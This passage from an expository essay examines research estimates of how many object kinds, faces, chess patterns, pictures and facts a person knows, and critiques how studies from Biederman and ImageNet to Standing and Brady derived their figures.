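Several research groups have since compiled lists of object categories for other purposes. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) compiled the one closest to Biederman's, in *THINGS*, because they wanted a broad set of pictures for vision research. They started with about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness and kept the 8,671 most concrete nouns. They then removed places, occupations, extinct animals, internal organs, fabrics and much else, leaving 3,397 words. Merging synonyms and splitting words with two meanings, such as "bat", gave 3,228 concepts.

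For each concept, the researchers then showed one picture to at least ten people and asked them to name it. This eliminated 1,374 concepts and left 1,854. For 706 of those eliminated, people used a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. They named another 630 inconsistently, and for the remaining 38 they named the whole object when the picture was meant to show a part.

This is close to the 1,600 Biederman got from his 30 pages. The agreement gives some support to his first factor, though both counts start from English nouns and depend on the researchers' judgement about what to exclude. Hebart and colleagues say their list is incomplete. The naming test also measures which names people use, not how many kinds they know, since a person who calls a blue jay a bird may still be able to recognize a blue jay. The 3,228 concepts that went into the test may be nearer the number of nameable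 kinds. That count is slightly above Biederman's doubled figure, even though the researchers had already excluded whole classes of familiar things.

| Source | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Biederman | Readily identifiable kinds, scaled up from 30 dictionary pages | 1,600 |
| Hebart and colleagues | Kinds that people named as expected from a picture | 1,854 |
| Hebart and colleagues | Kinds that went into the naming test | 3,228 |
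| Xiao and colleagues | Object labels in photographs of places | 5,650 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Object words in WordNet, scaled up from a 2% sample | 27,000 |

Of the figures here, the 5,650 labels come closest to a count based on observation, because the researchers collected photographs of places and labelled whatever was in them. But they chose the places from a dictionary, and a list built this way favours common objects over rare ones.

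The last number is close to 30,000 only by coincidence. Xiao and colleagues included synonyms and the names of individual species, which often have both a scientific name and a common one. Most people wouldn't know many of these words. About 2,500 words for places were reduced to 908 categories, and the same ratio would reduce 27,000 object words to fewer than 10,000 categories. The true number is probably even lower, because objects have more synonyms than places do.

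More recent lists haven't settled the question. *Concept-pedia*, a 2025 project, includes a set of 9,837 visual concepts for testing computer vision systems, but that is the number of concepts in the test, not the number a person knows.

### How other researchers used the figure

Biederman's number became a target for computer vision. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) recall the design of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began in the 2000s to train computers to recognize objects. They cite Biederman for the idea that a typical six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects and learned enough from them to distinguish 30,000 more categories, and write that they had this scale in mind. But Biederman's 3,000 was a generous count of categories, and his 30,000 was the number of shapes within them. He mentioned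 six-year-olds only to estimate vocabulary and check the rate of learning.

Later papers also changed the number in other ways. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, cite Biederman for the claim that people can categorize "at least tens of thousands" of objects and scenes. This turns his deliberately high estimate into a minimum. Xiao and colleagues cite him for about 1,000 basic-level objects, which is lower than his dictionary count.

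It is also unclear how much the figure determined ImageNet's size. It probably gave the team a sense of scale, but they took the list of categories from WordNet. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to cover most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun meanings. Li's slides for *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010) gave a target of 40,000. She calculated that checking 10,000 candidate pictures for each, with three people looking at every picture for half a second, would take 19 years of continuous work, so the team hired tens of thousands of people online. The collection ended up with 21,841 categories.

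ImageNet's size is not evidence that people know 20,000 or 30,000 kinds of object, because many of its categories are subtypes of the same basic kind. It has more than 800 kinds of bird, and an early version had 147 categories of dog. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) grouped 1,860 ImageNet categories into 308 basic-level ones. At the same rate, all 21,841 categories would reduce to about 3,600, although the rate may well differ in the rest of the collection.

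Repeated citations of Biederman's figure aren't independent support for it either. Li wrote her doctoral thesis, *Visual Recognition* (2005), under Perona, and her examiners included Biederman and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Koch also co-authored the best-known work in neuroscience that uses the figure.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) investigated how many different things a single neuron responds to. In earlier recordings from this part of the brain, which is important for memory, some neurons fired at several pictures of one celebrity but not at 100 pictures of other people and things. An average session used only 88 pictures, so such a neuron could also respond to many things that the researchers never showed, and the recordings did not establish that it stood for just one person or object.

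Waydo and colleagues used data from 1,425 neurons in 11 patients to estimate the share of all pictures that would make a typical neuron fire. The values that best fitted the recorded responses averaged 0.54%. At that rate, a neuron would respond to an average of about half a picture per session, so most would respond to one picture or none. Citing Biederman, they assumed that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them.

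The researchers assumed Biederman's figure, so the recordings don't test it. If people recognize only 5,000 objects, the same percentage gives 27 objects per neuron. The percentage is also uncertain. Waydo and colleagues put it between 0.2% and 1%, which widens the range to 20 to 300 objects. They also suggest that the neurons might signal how familiar or recent something is, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things a person is currently tracking.

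Biederman's number also doesn't match the pictures the patients saw. The pictures showed celebrities, landmarks and members of the patients' own families, but Biederman was counting kinds of object. He set faces aside as a possible special case, though he accepted that people can recognize thousands of them. Waydo and colleagues therefore needed a total that included all the individual people and places a patient could recognize.

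## Individuals and expert patterns: faces and chess

Counts of words and kinds of object leave out most of the individual people an adult knows, because the Ghent list excluded names and Biederman did not count faces. They also leave out much of what specialists learn, such as the arrangements of pieces a chess master recognizes at a glance. The available estimates suggest that an average adult knows a few thousand faces and a chess master knows ten thousand to several hundred thousand patterns.

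### Listing faces from memory

In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) estimated how many faces people know, as opposed to how many they could learn. Knowing a face takes more than remembering one photograph. People easily recognize a face they know in a new picture, but a change of picture can disrupt recognition of an unfamiliar face. People can also know a face without knowing the name. Commuters, for example, often recognize fellow passengers they have never spoken to.

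The participants were 25 students at two Scottish universities, with an average age of 24. Each spent an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people. They could include anyone whose face they could picture clearly or believed they would recognize, and a description such as "school janitor" was enough if they didn't know the name. The researchers supplied headings such as neighbours and shop staff, and encouraged participants to work through their lives one period at a time. For famous people, they paid a penny per name and raised the rate by a penny after every hundred names.

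| Average number of faces listed | Personally known | Famous |
|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | 40 | 31 |
| Last five minutes | 21 | 16 |
| Whole hour | 362 | 290 |
| Projected total with unlimited time | 549 | 395 |

Participants were still adding people when the hour ended, but the rate had fallen in a roughly straight line. For personally known faces, Jenkins and colleagues extended the line to the point where nobody would think of anyone new, at 145 minutes. The area under the line gives the number of people listed, and the part after the first hour is (85/145)², or about 34%, of the whole. The 362 people listed in the hour are therefore about 66% of the eventual total, which is 362 divided by 0.66, or about 549.

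In a pilot study, ten other people spent five weeks listing faces they knew personally, and they averaged 429. That is 22% lower than the projection by Jenkins and colleagues and closer to the 362 that the students listed in one hour, though Jenkins and colleagues say it agrees well with their projection.

### The faces that recall misses

People can recognize many faces that don't come to mind when they make a list. To find out how many, the researchers needed a large set of faces to test. Twelve members of their laboratory group spent three months listing public figures, until nobody had added a name for two weeks. The final list had 3,441 people, and the researchers found two photographs of each.

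The same 25 students then looked at all 6,882 photographs and said whether they recognized each face. On average, they said they recognized 1,145 people in one set and 1,211 in the other, but just 775 in both. Jenkins and colleagues counted only these 775 as known.

The test had no photographs of strangers, so it could not directly measure how often people said yes by mistake. Requiring two yeses removes most random mistakes. Participants would have produced roughly these totals if they always recognized the faces they knew and said yes at random to about 18% of the rest. In that case, they really knew about 690 of the 775 faces.

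Among the public figures in the test, participants recognized 4.62 for every one they had recalled. Jenkins and colleagues used this ratio to scale up the projected total of 944 faces, famous and personally known. Multiplying the averages gives about 4,360, but the paper reports 4,240 and doesn't explain the difference. The researchers rounded 4,240 up to 5,000 because they were aiming only for the right order of magnitude. Individual estimates ranged from 1,031 to 8,579. Counting a face as known if the person recognized either photograph raises the average to about 6,000.

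The scaling seems to mistakenly correct twice for faces that people would have recalled after the hour ended. The ratio of 4.62 compares recognition with what people recalled in one hour, so it already accounts for those faces, and the unlimited-time projection includes them too. Applying the ratio to the 652 faces people actually listed gives about 3,000.

More than half of this total consists of personally known faces, but the ratio used to estimate their number comes entirely from famous ones. Testing the ratio on personally known faces would require photographs of people from every part of each participant's life. Jenkins and colleagues argue that similar memory mechanisms handle both kinds of face, which is plausible, but people might be better at listing old classmates than actors. The total would be about 2,200 if the ratio for personally known faces were half as large, and about 4,700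 if it were twice as large.

About 1,250 faces of the total need no scaling. These are the faces that participants listed plus those they recognized in both photographs, minus the overlap. The average student in this study therefore probably knew at least a thousand faces, and a few thousand is a reasonable estimate.

People differ widely in how many faces they recognize. The number a participant recognized in one set of photographs had a correlation of 0.96 with the number in the other, so chance explains little of the variation on this test. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that some people pay more attention to faces or meet more people. A group of 25 students can't show the full range. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a 2025 survey of people with lifelong face blindness, 20 of 29 said they could reliably recognize fewer than ten people out of context. They arrived at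 these numbers by making lists, so the fairest comparison is with the 652 faces the students listed, which is still far more.

A shared inventory could include many of the famous faces, although about 39% of the famous people that participants recalled were apparently missing from the laboratory's list. Personally known faces, such as a school janitor's, are a bigger problem because hardly anyone outside the person's own circle knows them.

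### Chess patterns

Estimates of what chess masters know come from a test in which players look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. In one experiment, masters placed about 77% of the pieces correctly and good amateurs about 35%. Most of the masters' advantage disappears when the pieces are on random squares, so general memory ability can't explain it. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. On this account, a master can remember a castled king behind three pawns as one item, while a beginner has to remember four.

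Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that year to simulate this. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program picked out a conspicuous piece and checked whether the pieces around it formed a pattern it had stored. If they did, it put a label for the pattern into a short-term memory that held seven labels. It then moved to another piece. When the short-term memory was full or no conspicuous pieces remained, it used the labels to rebuild the board. Storing more patterns improves recall because the program recognizes more of the board and each label can stand for a larger group.

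The program performed like a good amateur, so Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated to estimate how many patterns a master would need. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) gives the result as 10,000 to 100,000, which other writers often simplify to 50,000.

A later simulation in Gobet and Simon (1996), *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, shows why such an extrapolation is imprecise. A related program learned up to 70,000 patterns, and its recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. If a researcher extends such a curve to a master's score to estimate the number of patterns, a small error in the score or the slope changes the estimate by a large factor.

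The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 patterns was far too high. If one stored pattern covered both the white and the black version of an arrangement, the number would fall by half, and it would fall further if the same pattern also applied elsewhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players real positions with left and right swapped, which keeps the relations between the pieces but changes their locations. Masters' recall fell from 77.3% to 62.9%, and the average drop for all players was 10.3 percentage points. Their program, which stored each pattern with its exact location, showed a similar drop of 11.4 points.

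This is good evidence that location matters, but the evidence on colour is weaker. Reflecting the board from top to bottom, so that white and black swap places, made no reliable difference to the players. The program, which stored colours, lost only about two points from this reflection, so the experiment could hardly have detected colour-specific patterns in people. Holding could still be right about some of the halving. The experiment also tested how players store patterns, not how many they have.

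### From 50,000 patterns to 300,000

The higher estimate comes from *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, in which Gobet and Simon showed chess positions to 20 players for between one and sixty seconds. They chose the sizes of three simulated memories to match what players of different strengths recalled after five seconds, from both real and random positions. The sizes were 500 patterns for good amateurs, 10,000 for experts and 300,000 for masters.

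Gobet and Simon don't say explicitly why the number for masters rose, but they had changed the model. Its short-term memory now held three patterns instead of seven, in line with newer evidence on visual memory. They had also added templates, which are large patterns, often from familiar openings, with slots that a player can quickly fill with the details of a particular position. With a smaller short-term memory, each pattern has to cover more of the board, which probably raises the number of patterns required, while templates reduce the number.

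These assumptions have a large effect. With the template slots switched off, the program with 300,000 patterns recalled 63.5% of the pieces after five seconds. The 1996 program averaged 65.4% across memories of no more than 70,000 patterns. It had no templates either, but its score counted every pattern it recognized, without limit.

Even with templates, the larger program recalled about 8 percentage points less than real masters after five seconds. The program's recall rose by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in patterns between 10,000 and 300,000. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly 750,000 patterns. Gobet and Simon note that a few more templates might work just as well, and acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many patterns masters store.

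The number could also be too high. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that some of the experts' advantage comes from strategic knowledge that applies to positions that share no visible pattern. A model without such knowledge needs extra patterns to match the experts' performance.

Learning time doesn't rule out any of these totals. The program takes eight seconds to learn a new pattern, so learning 300,000 patterns would take about 670 hours, far less than the nearly ten years it takes to reach professional level.

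### Counting opening moves

Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, call the pattern estimates rough and indirect, and use game records to estimate a different kind of knowledge, the sequences of opening moves that players memorize. Databases list the established sequences. Chassy and Gobet found where one player first left these sequences in each of 76,562 games from 2008, and assumed that this player knew all the moves up to that point. Masters left after an average of 18 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and the weakest group after 14.

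The number of moves this depth implies depends on how many of the opponent's options a player prepares for. A master who prepares one answer to each of three options at every turn has to know 98,410 moves. With two options, the total is only 3,577. If players also prepare two choices of their own at every turn, the total exceeds a million. Chassy and Gobet prefer the middle figure, about 100,000.

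One check comes from two strong masters who could tell almost perfectly whether positions came from their own games. If that means they had memorized the games, each knew at least 30,000 moves. But recognizing a position is much easier than producing the moves that led to it, so this is weak evidence for a count of memorized sequences.

### Adding individuals and specialist knowledge to an inventory

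The face estimate is more reliable than the chess estimates because the researchers measured the ratio they used for scaling. A 20% error in that ratio changes the total by 20%. In the larger chess simulation, an error of 20 percentage points in recall changes the number of patterns about tenfold, and the number also depends on the size of short-term memory. Game records provide a direct measurement of depth, but the total depends mostly on an assumed number of options.

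Faces add a few thousand individuals to an average adult's inventory, which is small compared with 42,000 lemmas, although the adult may also know many facts about each familiar person. Chess patterns add almost nothing to the average because few people play seriously, but a master could know more chess patterns than words. An inventory of what most people know can therefore be about right for the average person and still miss most of what a particular expert knows.

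The missing knowledge can also be very narrow. Chassy and Gobet describe a study in which players did much worse on positions from openings they didn't play. Outside their speciality, grandmasters performed only like masters. Two chess experts may therefore need partly separate inventories. Simon and Gilmartin's range was meant to apply to any complex field, but it came from simulating chess. Chassy and Gobet note that measuring what a musician or a philosopher has learned would be much harder.

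Most chess patterns shouldn't count as concepts. In these models, moving a group of pieces one square produces a different pattern, though a player would probably see the same idea in both. Templates are closer to concepts, since one template covers many positions of the same type. Gobet and Simon expect a master to have several thousand templates, which would give a master about as many chess concepts as the number of faces an average person knows.

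## Pictures: from Standing's 10,000 to memory for detail

People can learn to recognize a photograph in a few seconds. In 1967 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then showed them pairs of one old and one new picture and asked which they had seen before. They chose correctly 98% of the time. In similar tests, people scored 90% with single words and 88% with short sentences. Standing, Conezio and Haber raised the number to 2,560 photographs in 1970, and people still scored about 90% after an average of a day and a half.

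These scores show that people remember a great many pictures, but not how the number remembered grows with the number seen. Standing (1973) investigated this in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* by varying the number of pictures from 20 to 10,000.

### Standing's experiment

Standing collected 11,000 ordinary photographs, which he compared to competent snapshots, and 1,200 vivid ones, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth rather than just a dog. He also took words at random from a dictionary of 25,000 common English words. Each group of students saw one set of items once, for five seconds per item, and knew that a memory test would follow. The sets had 20, 40, 100, 200, 400 or 1,000 items, and two more groups saw 4,000 and 10,000 ordinary pictures. Each group had five people, or ten if it saw vivid pictures.

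Two days later, the students saw pairs of items, one from their set and one new item from the same collection, and wrote down which looked more familiar. Standing showed at most 2,000 pictures a day, so the set of 10,000 took five days. That group took the test straight after the last session, on average two days and at most four days after seeing the pictures.

Standing counted two forgotten pictures for every error, because someone who has forgotten a picture still guesses right half the time. For *S* items shown, *T* test pairs and *E* errors, the number of items retained is *M* = *S*(*T* − 2*E*)/*T*.

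The group that saw 10,000 pictures made an average of 27.2 errors in 160 pairs, a score of 83%. A guess is right half the time, so doubling the errors gives 54.4 pairs in which people were guessing. That leaves 105.6 pairs, or 66%, in which they remembered the picture. At that rate, they would have remembered 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures.

| Items shown | Vivid pictures retained | Ordinary pictures retained | Words retained |
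|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 16 |
| 40 | 40 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 96 | 90 | 70 |
| 200 | 190 | 166 | 116 |
| 400 | 381 | 286 | 234 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 770 | 615 |
| 4,000 | – | 2,490 | – |
| 10,000 | – | 6,600 | – |

With only five people, the 95% margin of error on the 6,600 is about 950 either way. The group that saw 4,000 pictures retained a smaller share (62%) than the group that saw 10,000, but its members' scores varied nearly three times as much, so the difference is probably noise. The formula treats every picture as either remembered or forgotten. A vague sense of familiarity that led people to the right answer three times in four would count as half a remembered picture.

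Memory for pictures can also differ a great deal between people. Standing separately tested a gifted mathematician who reported having almost no mental imagery. The mathematician retained 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, compared with a group average of 770.

Choosing between two pictures is easy, so Standing tested whether his results held with more choices. Four people learned sets of 100 items and then had to pick one of them out of as many as 32, shown one after another. With 32 choices, they retained about 92 of 100 pictures, compared with 58 of 100 words.

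Recall was much harder than recognition. Ten people who had seen 200 pictures could describe about 52 of them from memory in 40 minutes, although a recognition test suggested that they had retained 175. That is about 3.4 times as many pictures as they described, lower than the ratio of 4.62 that Jenkins and colleagues found for famous faces.

### The power law and the million pictures

Standing plotted the number of items retained (*M*) against the number shown (*S*) on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. For ordinary pictures the line is log *M* = 0.93 log *S* + 0.08, or *M* ≈ 1.2 × *S*^0.93, which is a power law. Showing ten times as many pictures multiplies the number retained by 10^0.93, or about 8.5. Because the exponent is slightly below 1, the share retained falls slowly as the set grows, but the number retained never levels off. The exponent was 0.97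 for vivid pictures and 0.92 for words.

Standing extended the line for vivid pictures and calculated that someone who saw a million of them would retain 731,400. This calculation adds little evidence that picture memory is almost limitless, a claim people often cite his work to support. A million is a thousand times the size of the largest set of vivid pictures he tested, and he considered the law reliable only for sets of roughly 10 to 10,000 items. Between the sets of 400 and 1,000 vivid pictures, the number retained also grew more slowly than the line predicts, with an exponent of about 0.91. Continuing at that rate would give roughly 480,000 pictures retained out of a million.

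The correlations above 0.99 that Standing reports for the straight-line fit are also less impressive than they look, because the number retained is the number shown multiplied by the share retained. The number of ordinary pictures shown varied 500-fold, while the share retained varied only between 62% and 98%, so almost any pattern of shares within that range would have produced a very high correlation.

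The exponents also describe memory after only about two days. At 2,000 pictures a day, viewing a million would take 500 days, and the average picture would be about 250 days old by the end, so the exponents don't allow for that much forgetting. Fatigue could bias the law in the opposite direction. Standing went through the five days of viewing himself and called it "extremely gruelling and unpleasant". If tiredness caused some of the decline with larger sets, rested people might have done better.

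### Whether the gist is enough

In Standing's test, the new picture usually had little in common with the old one. Someone who remembered seeing a wedding, but no details of it, could still reject a picture of a beach. People may therefore have remembered only a short description of each of the 6,600 pictures. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) cites several researchers who interpreted the early experiments this way.

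Research on how often people miss large changes seemed to support the objection. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* (Huebner and Gegenfurtner, 2012) describes an experiment in which a researcher stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. People carrying a door then walked between them, and a different person took the researcher's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch.

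The descriptions would have to be fairly specific, though. A random set of 10,000 photographs would probably include many dogs and many streets, so remembering "a dog" would not rule out a new picture of a dog. One of Standing's participants wrote "Train crossing a trestle" in the recall test, and a description that specific would be enough for nearly every pair.

Brady and colleagues designed a test in which remembering the gist of a picture would often not help. Over five and a half hours, including breaks, fourteen adults looked at 2,500 pictures of single objects, each of a different kind, for three seconds per picture. They knew to remember details, but not which objects would be in the test or what the alternatives would be. Ten minutes after the last picture, they began a test of 300 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one new one. The new picture showed an object of a new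 kind, another example of the same kind, or the same object in a different state or pose, such as a bucket lying on its side instead of standing upright. The last column of the table gives their scores after Standing's correction for guessing.

| New picture in the pair | Correct answers | Objects retained, out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of a new kind | 92.5% | 2,125 |
| Another example of the same kind | 87.6% | 1,880 |
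| Same object in another state or pose | 87.2% | 1,860 |

People who remembered only the kind of object would have scored 50% when both objects in a pair were of the same kind. The high scores are strong evidence that people keep more than the gist, at least when they are trying to memorize details. Brady and colleagues use a method of Landauer's to convert the scores into 13.8 bits per object for its kind, or 17.8 bits with the details included.

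People could choose the right picture by remembering any detail that distinguished it from the other, so, as Brady and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show that people store anything like a photograph. Each object also appeared in only one test pair, so the scores don't show whether people remembered both which bucket they saw and which way up it was. People were tested on the same day they saw the pictures, so the results are not directly comparable with Standing's.

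Brady and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize an old picture by itself, which a choice between two pictures can't show. During the viewing session, they asked people to press a key whenever a picture came up again. Between 0 and 1,023 other pictures separated each of the 396 repeats from its original. People caught 96% of the repeats overall and about 80% at the longest gap, which was roughly two hours. They pressed the key by mistake for 1.3% of new pictures, so guessing can't explain the result. This task didn't test memory for detail, because remembering the kind of object was enough to recognize a repeat.

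Huebner and Gegenfurtner made the alternatives harder in a different way, by using a computer measure of colour and pattern to choose similar-looking ones. They showed 16 students 219 photographs for three-quarters of a second each. The students scored 90% against unrelated pictures, about 89% against pictures that resembled the original in either theme or appearance, and 79% against pictures that resembled it in both. Standing's formula would put the share of pictures retained at 80% using the unrelated alternatives and 59% using the most similar ones. The estimate of how many pictures a person remembers therefore depends partly on the alternatives the researcher chooses.

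### Interference between examples of one kind

Because Brady and colleagues used objects of different kinds, people seldom had to keep two similar ones apart. For *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects* (2010), Konkle, Brady and colleagues showed 18 people 2,800 objects, with up to 16 examples of each kind. People then had to tell the first example they had seen of a kind from a new one. They scored 88.6% when they had seen only one example of that kind. The score fell by about two percentage points each time the number of examples doubled, reaching 82% with 16.

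That is a small drop for 15 extra backpacks, but a large one compared with the effect of adding unrelated pictures. Scores fell from 91% in the 1970 study, which used 2,560 photographs, to 83% in Standing's test with 10,000. Konkle and colleagues conclude that a handful of similar objects interfered about as much as 7,500 unrelated pictures. The experiments they compare used different materials and delays, but their own repeat-detection task gave a similar result. In that task, having seen 16 examples of a kind reduced performance about as much as having more than 1,000 other pictures between the original and its repeat.

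Konkle and colleagues then asked what makes similar objects easier to keep apart in memory. They had people rate how much the examples of each of 200 kinds of object varied in colour and shape, and how many subtypes each kind had. People had less trouble with kinds that had many subtypes, but variety in colour or shape made no reliable difference. The colour and shape ratings did predict how quickly people could find an object in a crowded display, so they weren't simply poor measures.

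This suggests that people remember pictures with the help of concepts they already have. People can more easily remember which of two cars they saw if one was a taxi and the other a hearse. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes related work by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski, who argue that visual memory is hard to separate from memory for meaning in experiments with pictures of real things.

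People may also recognize a picture by something other than its main subject. Konkle and colleagues describe an experiment by Vogt and Magnussen in which people saw more than 400 photographs of doors and could tell them from new ones about 85% of the time. When the researchers edited out light fixtures, signs and other surroundings, performance dropped by 20%.

### How long the pictures last

Later accounts sometimes make picture memory sound more durable than Standing found. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, write that his participants saw 10,000 pictures over three days and still scored better than 90% a week later. In the original experiment, the viewing took five days, and participants scored 83% on pictures they had seen an average of two days and at most four days earlier. A score of 90% would mean that people retained 8,000 pictures, rather than the 6,600 implied by 83%.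 Woodman and Polyn also describe the result as memory for visual details, which Standing couldn't test because he paired each picture with an unrelated alternative.

Konkle and colleagues cite Standing's estimate that people retained 992 of 1,000 vivid pictures, but leave out that the test came immediately after viewing. A different group, tested two days later, retained 880. This implies people forgot roughly 11% of the pictures in two days, though the immediate group had only six people.

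In Standing's largest test, people did equally well on pictures from each of the five days, but some forgetting could have gone unnoticed. Standing suggested that growing fatigue might have made the later pictures harder to learn, cancelling out the advantage of having seen them more recently. There were also only about 160 answers for each day, too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

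Scores can also stay high while memories weaken. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, argue that a person can recall a memory as long as its strength is above a threshold. If most memories start well above the threshold, they can all fade steadily for some time with little effect on the score. The score then drops quickly when many cross the threshold at about the same time. Kornell and Bjork write about recall, but the same reasoning should apply to recognition. High scores after two days therefore don't show that the memories will last for years.

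More recent experiments do find forgetting within a day. In *Image memorability depends on interference in memory* (2025), people who took a recognition test immediately did better than those who took it after 24 hours, both on pictures that people tend to remember and on ones they tend to forget.

The longest delays come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a brain-imaging project. Researchers planned to show each of eight people 10,000 photographs three times over 40 sessions, according to *Re-expression of CA1 and entorhinal activity patterns preserves temporal context memory*. *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used these data, with delays of up to about 300 days, and three datasets covering shorter periods.

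Their model places each picture in a space where similar pictures lie close together. Over time, the memory of each picture drifts in a random direction. The model classifies a picture as seen if any stored memory is close enough to it. It fitted the 300-day data best when memories drifted quickly at first and more slowly later. A constant rate could not match both the rapid forgetting within a session and the slow forgetting over months. Differences in drift rate between people accounted for 59% of the differences in their performance.

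This way of modelling memory can also explain false recognition. Zhao and colleagues found that people more often said they had seen a new picture if they had earlier seen a similar one. Across all four datasets, the model predicted people's answers best when distance between pictures was based on meaning rather than simple visual features. That fits Konkle and colleagues' finding that subtypes matter more than colour or shape.

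Traces that people can't consciously recall may last for weeks. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* (2025), people saw unfamiliar objects that were hard to name, then took a new recognition test about three weeks later. Having seen an object in the earlier session led to more correct recognitions, but also more false ones. Some information about the objects had survived, but people could not always tell why an object felt familiar.

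### What a remembered picture adds to the count

These experiments measure how many pictures a person remembers well enough to recognize them against a particular set of alternatives, not how many concepts the person has. Someone who remembers pictures of 16 backpacks has 16 memories but only one concept of a backpack, which they had before the experiment began. The memories may contain a few facts, such as that one of the backpacks was purple, but a correct answer doesn't show which ones.

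Young children also do well at this, although they know far fewer words than adults. Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, adapted the method of Brady and colleagues for four- and six-year-olds. The children saw 100 pictures that might appear in the test, but weren't told to remember them. Four-year-olds then chose the picture they had seen 95% of the time when the alternative was a new kind of object, 94% when it was another example of the same kind, and 86% when it was the same object in another state. These results suggest that a good memory for pictures doesn't depend on having an adult's store of knowledge, although the set was too small to show that children could match adults on thousands of pictures.

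The experiments did not find an upper limit on how many pictures people can remember. In Standing's experiment, people retained more pictures each time the set grew, and Brady and colleagues say that their 2,500 detailed objects did not reach the limit either. These results show only that any limit lies above the several thousand pictures people retained, and the largest total depended on how long people were willing to keep looking at pictures. The results don't establish Woodman and Polyn's stronger claim that visual long-term memory has no limit in time or quantity.

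These retention rates also don't automatically apply to everything a person sees, because Standing's participants were concentrating on learning the pictures for a test. Applying the rates to a sixteen-hour day, at his pace of one picture every 5.6 seconds including the gaps, would mean treating the day as about 10,000 studied pictures. Dayan, Kreichman and Gilaie-Dotan (2026), in *During less engaging encoding conditions visual long-term memory is more limited than previously assumed*, report that people remember less when the task engages them less. Draschkow, Reinecke and colleagues, in *The lower bounds of massive memory*, had people look for distorted objects among normal ones and then gave them a surprise memory test. The participants did better than chance, even when the test required memory for details, so people retain some of what they see without trying.

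## Facts: why they are harder to count, and what has been tried

Most people will agree at once that zebras don't wear overcoats, though few have considered it before. They probably work it out from what they know about zebras and overcoats. The total depends heavily on whether such facts count as already known, because people can work out far more facts than they could learn one at a time. There is also no dictionary of facts, so researchers can't take a sample and scale up as they do with words.

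### Explicit and tacit belief

Philosophers treat this as a problem about belief, their general term for taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets. That person presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but it isn't plausible that they store each of these beliefs separately. Philosophers who regard beliefs as stored representations usually respond by calling a belief explicit if the mind contains a representation with that content, and tacit if the person believes it without one. Only explicit beliefs would then be facts in the sense of stored propositions.

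The problem also arises with everyday beliefs that involve no endless series of numbers. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines a woman named Cynthia with four bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in her refrigerator door. She also believes, for example, that at least three bottles are in the refrigerator and that there is cheap beer in the kitchen. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, including location, price and brand, with ten options for each, she has a billion (10⁹) beliefs about her beer. Storing just 1% of them would take ten million representations. Ten true ways to describe the price of a beer are hard to think of, but even three options in each respect would give 3⁹, or about 20,000, beliefs.

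A common test counts something as a tacit belief if the person could quickly derive it from what they explicitly believe. Quickness is a matter of degree, so the test gives no sharp line between what people tacitly believe and what they could only work out. It also seems to count too many things as beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3. But Schwitzgebel argues that most people have no belief about 112 until they do the sum.

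Counting only the explicit beliefs would avoid that problem, but researchers would then need to identify them. Cynthia might store the fact that she has Lucky Lager and infer that she has beer, or she might store both. Timing her answers to questions about each might help, but the time also depends on how long she takes to process the words. Schwitzgebel concludes that the distinction has no empirical support and isn't real. This seems too strong for arbitrary facts. Someone who knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia can't have derived it from general principles, so they must have retained something specific about it. The difficulty is greatest for facts that a person could have either stored or inferred, which include most everyday knowledge.

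People may also store some knowledge in a form that doesn't divide into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that beliefs are more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, with no further inference. A map of 1,000 places requires 2,000 coordinates, but those coordinates determine 499,500 distances between pairs of places. Someone who remembers such a map could be counted as storing 2,000 facts, about half a million facts, or one map.

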